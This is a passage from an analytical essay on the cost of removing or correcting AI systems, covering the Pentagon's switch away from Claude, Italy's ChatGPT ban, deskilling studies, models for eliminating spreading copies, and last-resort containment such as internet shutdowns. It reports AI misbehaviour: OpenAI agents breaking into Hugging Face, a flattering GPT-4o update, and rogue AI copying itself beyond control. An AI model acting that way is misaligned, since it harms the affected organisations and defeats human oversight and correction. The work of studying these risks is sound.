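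The order was six months old on 27 August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the transition was complete, that the Maven work had finished "months ago" and that the rest would be done by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. He named as substitutes models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

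So the removal took roughly seven months, somewhat longer than the order allowed but far less than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. If Maven really was finished months before September, Palantir needed perhaps four or five months for it. One likely reason for the speed is that work on approving replacements had already begun. xAI had agreed terms for classified use by the time of the order, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon was also at war and had a presidential deadline, so it may have rushed reviews that would normally sit in a queue.

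The official account may also understate the disruption. Michael had led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reasons to make the switch look easy. The people who predicted trouble had their own motives, since many of them liked Claude and wanted to keep it. "Transitioned" might mean that a new model has replaced the old one, even if some of the workflows around it no longer work as they did. And 90% of the systems may not be 90% of the work, because people tend to leave the difficult ones until last. The claim of "no operational impact" is consistent with staff searching datasets in Excel if "operational" means military operations and the time was lost in offices. Measurements of output before, during and after the change would be better evidence than either man's statement, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published any.

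There doesn't seem to be a published cost either. Saunders called it "substantial" without giving a figure. Anthropic's contract was worth up to \$200 million and Palantir's Maven-related contracts potentially more than \$1 billion, but these are prices for providing the software. Removing Claude could cost much less than either amount, or more if enough working time was lost. An estimate would require the hours that Palantir and other contractors spent rebuilding, the cost of the new approvals, and the value of the work staff failed to get done. Much of the rebuilding may have been done under existing contracts, which would make its cost hard for outsiders to find.

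Even if its cost were known, the Pentagon case would be a poor guide to removing an AI system that had become dangerous. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms but had no complaint about Claude's behaviour, so it could keep the model running during a war while engineers prepared the replacement. That overlap spares an organisation most of the running loss. In the hospital example, if the old model could safely stay on until the new one worked, the \$150 million running loss would shrink to almost nothing and the \$800 million would remain. If the model were harming patients, the hospitals would have to switch it off on the first day and bear the full running loss.

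Other conditions also made the removal easier. Before the order, Anthropic had offered to help with a smooth move to another provider. Several rivals had models of similar ability and wanted the business. Claude did nothing to prevent its removal, and there were no unauthorised copies of it on outside servers. Kahn told Scientific American that the military was using it mostly as a chatbot on top of existing software and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. An agent with permission to act in dozens of other systems would presumably take longer to remove.

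In some respects the Pentagon was a hard place to do this, because it has classified networks and approval procedures that few companies share. An ordinary firm with the same amount of software around a model might finish sooner, but it is less clear whether it would be given seven months.

The Pentagon's next removal should be easier. Michael now calls relying on a single model a mistake. On the All-In podcast in March, as Ma reports, he said that he wanted several suppliers on the same terms because "I need redundancy". *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers change models safely. European banks already have to keep exit plans for their important technology suppliers. All of this makes changing models easier. Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT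 much better than Claude. If so, actual output eventually exceeded normal output. While rival models keep improving, waiting for a substitute can make a removal easier, which works against the growing difficulty caused by integration.

The change of model did cause a less visible loss, because operators who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn worries that, early on, people will check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. $R$ therefore falls later than the day the new model starts running. Output is back to normal only when people can use the replacement as well as they used Claude. That could take longest for the keenest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows.

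### Working without AI

When the Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, it learned little about how well its staff could work without any. They might have to do so if every available model had the same fault, or if the only way to stop one system were to shut down infrastructure that its rivals also use.

The closest thing to a national experiment took place in Italy in 2023. On 31 March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. ChatGPT was four months old and few firms had built anything around it, so the ban tested dependence on a system that was hardly integrated into firms' work. Because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, economists could compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere, using their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store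 and share code. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in Italian output after the ban and subtracts the change in the other countries over the same days. It assumes that the two would have moved together without the ban.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways to bypass the ban rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They conclude that people quickly found ways around the ban, but that looking for them disrupted their work.

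*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found different results. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

In *Beyond Code*, Sardar Bonabi, Sarah Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and skill acquisition by 8.4%. In their data, the productivity gain goes mainly to novices, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices did better without ChatGPT.

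How can one ban halve output, raise it and lower it by a few per cent? Part of the disagreement is only about time. The ban covered about 17 Italian working days. A 50% fall on two of them averages out at

$$\frac{2 \times 50\%}{17} \approx 6\%,$$

which is close to what Bonabi and colleagues find. The match may be a coincidence, since the samples and measures of output differ, but it shows that a frightening number for two days and a dull one for a month can describe the same area under the curve.

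The conflicting findings on novices are harder to reconcile. The first analysis covers professionals, the second a wider group, and the third everyone writing open-source code in three countries. They also measure different things, and a novice who posts more code without ChatGPT may be posting smaller pieces or solving easier problems. All three treat the Italians they study as having lost access, though many had never used ChatGPT and others still reached it through a foreign connection. This should push the estimates towards zero, and by different amounts if experienced programmers are better at getting round a block. None of the analyses measures work outside GitHub.

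The evidence that holds up suggests that Italian programmers lost between almost nothing and a few per cent of their output when they went without the best-known chatbot for a month in spring 2023, possibly with a larger drop at first. Those numbers shouldn't be applied to 2026, when programmers give AI agents whole tasks and not just questions.

Some of the more recent evidence comes from people who were unwilling to work without AI. In early 2025, METR, a US organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on about half of them, chosen at random. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR started a larger experiment that August. In February 2026 it reported that it could no longer trust the results, because many developers didn't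 want to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

Those refusals show that developers had come to dislike working without AI, but that dislike is a bad measure of the output they would lose. The 2025 experiment had just shown that developers were wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their speed. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which gave people another reason to stay away. But developers were probably holding back the tasks on which AI helped them most, so the experiment would understate the loss. Among developers who returned from the first experiment, METR's new estimate was that AI cut the time a task took by 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. An analyst estimating $h$ for a software company from such data has to correct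 for the people and tasks that never entered the experiment, but has little information for doing so.

*“Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!”* (2026) gives a closer view, though its sample is very small. Ten knowledge workers who often used language models kept a diary for four days while they went without them. They found gaps in how they carried out their tasks, and some took back parts of the work that they valued doing themselves. They also noticed how far colleagues and workplaces now took the use of AI for granted. This last finding suggests that experiments on individuals miss the effect of shared expectations. If everyone's deadlines assume AI, one person who goes without it falls behind, but a whole office that goes without it might move its deadlines. The loss from removing a system everywhere could therefore be smaller than the sum of individual losses, because expectations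 adjust, or larger, because nobody is left to take over the work.

A four-day study of ten volunteers is too short and too small to show which is true. The volunteers also knew when the models would come back, so they could postpone the hardest work, whereas people who expected a permanent removal would have to learn to do it.

### When users want the old model back

Removing an AI system can fail even when a good substitute is available immediately. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth and manner, and some saw it as a companion. They protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back. They soon did.

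By the measures used for the hospitals, the cost of recovery here was almost zero. OpenAI ran the servers, nobody had to rebuild ChatGPT, and the gap in output was small or negative. But the users had lost a particular model, and a more capable one did not replace it for them. In Verbruggen's terms, they put nearly all the weight on identity. The removal itself caused their distress, so the distress counts as collateral damage and belongs in the cost of recovery. OpenAI's wish to keep its subscribers probably had more to do with the reversal, but it is not part of that cost.

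In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A model with that fault may be unusually good at attracting people who will object to losing it, even without any intent to do so.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had worked on the personality of later models in response to complaints. The figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because free users had been unable to choose it since August. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still a lot of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

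In this case, at least, waiting six months made removal less disruptive, because it gave people time to move to other models and OpenAI time to make those models more agreeable. OpenAI could wait because it saw GPT-4o as merely out of fashion, and the model could safely stay in service. If OpenAI had urgently needed to withdraw it in August, people who were already angry would have borne the full loss at once.

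### Whether reliance makes removal dearer

People who rely on a system stop practising the work it does. If their skills fade, they lose more when the system is removed, so they become less willing to give it up and rely on it further. This feedback would raise the cost of recovery even if nobody connected more software to the system.

To see how strong it might be, return to the hospitals. Suppose that a complete stop to scheduling would cost \$12.5 million a day, and that staff working by hand can at first cover 60% of it, which leaves the familiar gap of \$5 million. If their skills halve every three years, they cover 30% after three years and 15% after six. With the same 60 days to a replacement, the lost service grows like this:

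| Years of relying on the model | Work staff can cover | First day's loss | Lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | \$5 million | \$150 million |
| 3 | 30% | \$8.75 million | \$262.5 million |
| 6 | 15% | \$10.6 million | \$319 million |
| Very many | 0% | \$12.5 million | \$375 million |

On these assumptions, the feedback ends once nobody can do the work by hand, because there are no more skills to lose. The lost service then levels off at two and a half times its starting value. It would rise further only if something else increased, such as the amount of work the hospitals give the model. The wait for a replacement might also lengthen if nobody is left who can say what a good schedule looks like.

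*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how several such things could grow together. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition pushes each firm or government to go along, since one that keeps humans in the work out of caution falls behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce each other. For instance, a company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying against limits on AI. People could end up with little influence over what happens to them even if no AI system deceives anyone or resists shutdown.

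The argument implies that the cost of recovery rises in ways an organisation would not see in its own accounts. A single hospital might keep its own schedulers' skills up to date, but if every hospital stops hiring schedulers, colleges will stop training them and there will be nobody to hire in an emergency. The party that would order the removal may also weaken. These changes leave fewer recovery actions and make each one less likely to succeed.

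Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how far this has gone. Their argument depends on AI taking over most of what institutions rely on people for, and on people failing to use their remaining influence, or AI itself, to defend their position. The Pentagon's experience partly counts against them. When it found that it depended on one company, it spent months reducing that dependence, driven only by its own fear of losing access. But it did so by bringing in more AI companies, and nobody there seems to have proposed going back to analysts with spreadsheets, which supports the larger point.

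There is some direct evidence that skills fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the fall, it did so among experienced doctors and within months, much faster than the invented three-year half-life. However, the study did not assign patients at random, and the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the same period.

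Other experiments concern skills that people never acquire. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice and then took it away for the exam. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than students who never had one, but 17% worse in the exam. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

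The same two experiments also provide evidence that using AI does not always weaken learning. When Bastani and colleagues gave students a version that offered hints but not answers, the harm to their exam results largely disappeared. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. In their analysis of the Italian ban, Bonabi and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT helped developers pick up new skills, but they measured activity on GitHub and did not test the developers without the chatbot. How people use a system seems to matter about as much as whether they use it. An employer who wants to limit the harm from removal could require staff to use the system in these slower ways, but would give up some of the speed that made it attractive.

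Skill loss also matters less when a second AI can take over. A hospital whose schedulers can no longer work without AI can still change suppliers, as the Pentagon did, and pay the replacement cost with only a short interruption. Skill loss does more harm when the substitutes fail together, for example because several models learned the same fault from similar training data, or because they all run on servers that someone has had to switch off.

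## How the number of copies raises the cost

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough suitable computers can run the model, so recovering control may mean stopping it in many places. The cost of recovery often depends less on the number of running copies than on who holds them and whether new ones appear while people are removing the old ones.

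### Who can stop which copies

| Copies | Who can stop them | Main recovery actions |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the provider | The provider, with one decision | Shut the model down, block its access to other systems |
| Run by licensed hosts, such as cloud companies | Each host | End the licence, get every host to delete the model |
| Made from openly published weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Take down the download pages, ban the model, get hosting companies to refuse it |
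| Authorised by nobody | Whoever owns the machines, once someone has found them | Search for the copies, close hosting services, cut networks |

A large provider may run thousands of copies of a model. Stopping ten times as many would cost it hardly any more, although more customers would probably suffer. However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems have no single off switch, because they run across many machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedures. When an automated monitor reports that an agent may be doing something dangerous, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

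A provider also has to know that the misbehaving copies are its own. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI has made problems easier to notice, but stopping the agents presumably never took much effort.

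US lawmakers have also focused on providers. A bill introduced that month would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (office of Representative Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In an emergency such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down its model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The order would go to the company, so it would work best for copies on the company's own machines.

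The cost of recovery rises with the number of hosts and hardly depends on whether each host runs ten copies or ten thousand. A provider that has licensed its model to 20 cloud companies needs all 20 to act. Most of them probably would, since they have signed contracts, but one might be in a country whose government wants to keep the model.

Developers who publish weights can take down their download pages, but can't recall files that people already have. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. Some modified versions may also inherit the original's faults. Most users would presumably give up a model if it became illegal or something better came out. That might be enough if the model is dangerous only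 when many people use it, but not if a single copy could do serious harm.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Withholding the licence would stop any copy of a model running on the chip, no matter who had made the copy. It would not affect chips already sold without the mechanism. The think tank says that countries would need to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips, and that today's versions would need better protection against tampering.

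### The chance of removing every copy

If, for example, responders remove each copy with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that they remove all $N$ copies is $0.999^N$.

| Copies | Chance of removing them all | Failure rate per copy needed for a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 1 in 500,000 |

If a method removes each copy independently with probability 0.999, responders should expect to miss about five copies out of 5,000. They will almost certainly not reach the recovered state if it is defined as "no copy runs anywhere". If the required probability of removing every copy is 0.99, the method is reliable enough for ten copies but not for 1,000. Responders then have to pay for a more reliable method, even if each removal is cheap.

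The independence assumption is often wrong. A provider's shutdown command might work on every copy or on none, in which case the chance of stopping all 5,000 is 0.999, the same as for one. So $N$ should count the removals that can fail separately, which for licensed copies might be the 20 hosts. Most real cases will fall between fully independent removals and all-or-nothing ones, because hosts share some software and make some of the same mistakes.

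Responders can also try again. If a second sweep removes each of the missed copies with probability 0.999, the chance of clearing all 5,000 rises from 0.007 to 0.995. But this works only if the first failures happened by chance. If responders missed a copy because nobody knew it existed, they will probably miss it again.

### When new copies replace the old ones

So far the number of copies has only gone down. If new ones keep appearing, as infections do with a computer worm, responders have to remove copies faster than others are made. Let $r$ be the number of new copies per existing copy per day, and let $d$ be the share that responders remove per day. After $t$ days, $N$ copies have become $Ne^{-(d-r)t}$, and this falls to a single copy when

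$$t = \frac{\ln N}{d - r}.$$

With 10,000 copies and $r = 0.1$, responders need 46 days if $d = 0.3$ and 460 days if $d = 0.12$. They remove copies only two and a half times as slowly in the second case, but recovery takes ten times as long because most of their effort goes into keeping up with new copies. If their work costs \$10 million a day, the total cost rises from \$460 million to \$4.6 billion. At $d = 0.1$, the number of copies never falls, however long responders work or however much they spend.

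The cost of recovery can therefore rise smoothly and still reach a point of no return, at $d = r$. People who prefer a yes/no end state are partly right, then, but an analyst who only checks which side of that point a system is on would not distinguish $d = 0.3$ from $d = 0.12$.

The starting number matters surprisingly little in this formula. A million copies would take 69 days at $d = 0.3$, compared with 46 for 10,000. That is because the formula has responders removing a fixed share of the copies each day, which means about 3,000 on the first day and three a day when ten are left. A team of a fixed size is more likely to have a maximum number it can handle. If it can remove 500 copies a day, again with $r = 0.1$, the result is very different:

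| Copies at the start | Days to clear them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 16 |
| 4,900 | 39 |
| 5,000 or more | Never |

At 5,000 copies, 500 new ones appear each day, which is the most the team can remove. If the team waits a day when there are 4,900 copies, it will face about 5,400 and never catch up on its own. If the authorities can hire a second team, the cost of recovery jumps by the price of that team. It becomes infinite only when nobody can add capacity fast enough.

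Both versions also treat $r$ as constant. The first assumes that responders remove the same share of the copies every day, and the second assumes that they can always remove the same number. In practice, they will probably remove the easiest copies first and then fall behind that pace. The formula also gives the time until the expected number of copies falls to one, not the time until none remain. If copies appear and disappear at random at the stated rates, the chance that all 10,000 are gone after 46 days is only about half. That chance reaches 0.99 after 67 days, or after about 600 days if $d = 0.12$.

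When weights are openly published, people can also start new copies from stored files, even after the last running copy has stopped. If they start two a day and responders keep $d - r$ at 0.2, about ten copies will be running at any time for as long as both continue.

Containment helps by lowering $r$. Stopping new copies altogether would cut the 460 days to 77, which saves \$3.8 billion at \$10 million a day. That saving alone would justify a containment measure that cost less than about \$50 million a day, including collateral damage. Isolating a few hosting companies might cost less than that, but cutting off a whole country's networks almost certainly wouldn't.

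### What it costs to remove invasive plants

There don't seem to be any published figures on how the cost of removing an AI model grows with the number of copies. Ecologists have measured something similar for weeds, which also spread while people are removing them. In the conference proceedings *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations, by 18 plant species, that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Workers treated each site and kept going back until they had found no plants for three years in a row.

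An hour of this work cost about \$96, including transport, herbicide and equipment. Multiplying the average hours by that rate gives these costs:

| Area at the start (hectares) | Infestations | Eradicated | Average cost if eradicated | Average cost so far if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 15 | 13 | \$6,000 | \$17,000 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 7 | 3 | \$17,000 | \$27,000 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 14 | 5 | \$144,000 | \$151,000 |
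| 101 to 1,000 | 13 | 3 | \$177,000 | \$1.7 million |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0 | – | \$4.1 million |

Work was still going on at the sites that hadn't been cleared, so some of them may have been cleared later. In every size class where any site had been cleared, the uncleared sites had already taken more work on average than the cleared ones, so greater effort can't explain the successes.

The table gives the area that workers had to search for plants. In all three successes between 101 and 1,000 hectares, the area they had to treat was less than one hectare. The data contain no success against a weed that covered hundreds of hectares.

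The cost of removing copies of an AI depends on how hard they are to find as well as how many there are. Ten copies at known addresses would be cheap to remove, but ten copies somewhere among a million rented servers could be very expensive, and most of the money would be spent on finding them. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) likewise considers both the area a weed covers and how easily people can reach and detect it.

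The largest projects may have been unfinished partly because they received too little work per hectare. They received about 16 hours per hectare, against roughly 800 for sites between 0.1 and 1 hectare, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn suggest that more might have cleared them. They also cite an Australian programme that almost eliminated a weed from 3,277 hectares in eight years, with 15,536 hours of work. The average unfinished Californian project between 101 and 1,000 hectares had used more hours than that. By contrast, a programme against the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* in North and South Carolina spent more than \$250 million over 45 years and cut the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, but did not eradicate the plant.

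When a weed has spread too far to eradicate, people can only hold it back, which Rejmánek and Pitcairn describe as usually "an infinite financial commitment". The yearly bill may still be bearable. The cost of recovery is infinite if the recovered state is defined as "no plants", but people could define it as "confined to a small area" and pay for that every year. They might likewise pay to limit the number of copies of an AI model that was a nuisance in small numbers.

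Some of the biology applies directly. In the opening chapter of the proceedings, Clout and Veitch list the accepted conditions for eradicating any population. These include removing individuals faster than they reproduce ($d > r$), being able to reach the entire population, and keeping it from coming back.

Weeds come back from seeds in the soil, much as models can come back from stored weights. *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, 2011) uses the infested area, yearly records of where workers found plants, and the longest time that seeds survive to estimate how long a programme will take. An equivalent estimate for AI would lack a maximum survival time, because a stored file can last as long as somebody keeps it. No waiting period would then prove that a model was gone, although its users might lose interest in it as better models came out.

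The dollar figures and the pace don't carry over to AI systems. Software can spread much faster than weeds, which take years, but responders can delete it remotely instead of visiting each site on foot, and a method that works on one copy will often work on identical ones. An AI system might also react to being removed, which a weed doesn't, and the people running it might go to court to keep it, which few landowners would do for a weed. The Californian data are good evidence that early removal is far cheaper and that searching can cost more than removing, but they can't provide a value for $r$ or $d$.

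### From one data centre to the power grid

Gruetzemacher ranks containment measures and groups them into three classes, which range from isolating a single facility, through restricting cloud regions and networks, to closing power and production. A developer can often take the mildest measures without outside help. He adds in a footnote that the step beyond a single data centre is probably large. An incident too big for one data centre, he argues, would probably involve copies in many places or many agents acting together, so closing two or three more would rarely be enough.

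The cost jumped similarly in the hospital example, from \$0.95 billion to \$4.95 billion, when the hospitals also had to close outside hosting. The cost can therefore stay fairly flat while copies multiply in places responders control, then rise steeply when the first copy runs elsewhere.

Gruetzemacher has no data for this, and the jump isn't inevitable. If a model runs in 12 data centres under licence, its provider can close three, see whether that solves the problem, and close the others only if it doesn't. The jump seems more likely when nobody has a list of the copies.

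How long a measure lasts also affects its cost. For accidents, such as AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs that people can soon reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices plunge. If a system is working against the responders, he would keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The same network restriction could therefore last an hour in one case and months in the other.

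### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to the worst case, in which a dangerous AI system has spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse and using specialised AI tools. Vermeer, who works at the US research organisation RAND, chose these options because they might work globally and because the United States could conceivably carry them out quickly and alone.

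The internet has very few central points that anyone could switch off. The US government would need control of nearly all the large backbone companies to stop traffic between networks, and most of them are probably based abroad. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown. Vermeer doubts that losing the system would hinder a capable AI much.

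Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through. Closing the busiest sites could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers even that immensely challenging.

The collateral damage would be enormous, because finance, public safety, traffic control, the armed forces and the control systems of essential industries all use the internet. Vermeer doesn't estimate it. The world economy produces about \$300 billion a day. If a shutdown stopped a third of that, which is an invented share, 46 days would cost about \$4.6 trillion, not counting deaths. Real losses might be smaller if people found other ways to work after the first weeks, or larger if food supplies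 broke down.

A shutdown would also only contain the system, and people would still have to coordinate its removal without the internet. In the earlier formula, a shutdown lowers $d$ as well as $r$. If it cuts $r$ from 0.1 to 0.02 and $d$ from 0.12 to 0.03, clearing 10,000 copies takes 921 days instead of 460, even though new copies appear at a fifth of the old rate. An expensive containment measure can therefore slow recovery if responders depend on the same infrastructure as the system.

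The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded in space to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer finds the effect highly uncertain, partly because buildings shield what is inside them. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold. As a deliberately extreme example, he calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse might also damage people's ability to respond more than it damages the AI, which would raise the cost of recovery.

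Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still speculative. One tool would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete copies of the system. These tools would damage infrastructure less than a pulse or a shutdown, and the authorities could give a hunting tool whole data centres to run on. However, a tool might need as much independence as its target to compete with it. People could then lose control of the tool as well, so the cost of recovery should include the chance of having to remove it.

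None of these options would clearly meet a high required probability of success. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread globally. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. Many commented that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. Their comments are weak evidence about how far a real system would spread, since the organisers wrote the spread into the scenario, but better evidence that officials would have few acceptable options if it happened.

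### Preparing for recovery in advance

All of this assumes present-day infrastructure, which people can change. Gruetzemacher thinks preparation can turn "impossible" recoveries into "extremely costly" ones because defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a highly capable AI can't get round, instead of having to outsmart it. Besides the physical shutdown switches for energy systems, he suggests robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorisation.

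He also wants countries to prepare for the damage that containment would do, for instance by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. This lowers the cost of existing containment actions, and he expects it to make leaders more willing to use them. Suppose preparation reduced the loss from the hypothetical internet shutdown from \$100 billion a day to \$60 billion, saving \$1.84 trillion over 46 days. If the chance of needing the shutdown were one in 1,000 a year, the preparation would be worth up to \$1.84 billion a year, and more if it also helped with storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

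Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable, at least compared with slowing AI development. That seems fair for food stocks, which governments have other reasons to keep, but less obvious for physical switches on every large power system. He doesn't estimate what those switches would cost. A system that authorises robots would need protection too, because a fault in it could stop them all. He admits that someone would first have to list every way in which recovery could become impossible, and that it is unclear which organisation could do this.

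The measures would also have to be international. A country that can shut down its own data centres within an hour has no such power over copies running abroad, and Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could handle a major incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

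## What it costs to correct a model instead of removing it

If a developer corrects a model instead of removing it, customers keep most of what they have built around it. The four main ways to correct a model, from cheapest to most expensive, are to go back to an earlier version, train the current one further, retrain from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), and train a new model from the beginning.

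Engineers first have to find out what the model does wrong and, ideally, when in training it began to do so. They then prepare data, train the model, test the result and deploy it. If they go back to an earlier version instead, they can skip preparing data and training.

### Going back to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users and restored the earlier version. The company said the full switch took about 24 hours. Rolling back needs almost no computing because the older weights already exist, but customers lose whatever the newer version did better, which can include fixes for other faults.

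Choosing which version to restore can be harder than restoring it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents that save their work as they go. In its example, an agent saves an approved document, then saves an edit that fails a required check, and then runs into an error. Software that restores the newest save brings back the failed edit. If the agent later repairs that edit, the finished document won't show that the agent restarted from the wrong save.

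The experiments involve files rather than model weights, but developers face much the same choice. The last version before the complaints may already have the fault, and if the fault entered early in training, every version has it. An old approval may also be out of date, for example if people have since found new ways to trick the model.

### Further training

Developers rarely publish what it costs to train a finished model further. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for about \$2 an hour, so renting a thousand of them for a week would cost about \$340,000. Repeating a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, would cost far more. For a small repair, paying staff to diagnose the fault and prepare the data probably costs more than renting the chips.

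New training can also change behaviour nobody meant to alter, so the developer has to repeat its other tests as well as the one for the fault.

### Retraining

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost \$490 million. It calculated the cost once from the price of renting the chips and again from the wear on purchased chips plus electricity, and got the same result. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is limited support for the cost figure. Epoch assumed that one large OpenAI training run lasted 90 to 165 days.

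Retraining from a checkpoint repeats only the training that came after it. If costs build up evenly, a checkpoint 80% of the way through a run like Grok 4's leaves \$98 million of computing to redo, and one 40% of the way through leaves \$294 million. With 64 checkpoints, engineers could find the last one without the fault in about six tests by halving the range each time. This works only if the fault persists once it appears and the test reliably detects it. An early checkpoint may not follow instructions yet, in which case engineers can't test it as they would a finished model.

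| Repair | Computing cost | Computing time | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Almost none | About a day to switch | Later improvements |
| Train further (a small job) | \$0.3 million | A week | Possibly some unrelated behaviour |
| Retrain from a checkpoint at 80% | \$98 million | 18 to 33 days | Everything learned after the checkpoint |
| Train afresh | \$490 million | 90 to 165 days | The whole model, including habits its users know |

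The last two rows combine Grok 4's cost with the duration of the OpenAI run, so they are only a rough guide. Retraining from scratch helps only if engineers have removed whatever caused the fault, since the same data and methods could produce it again.

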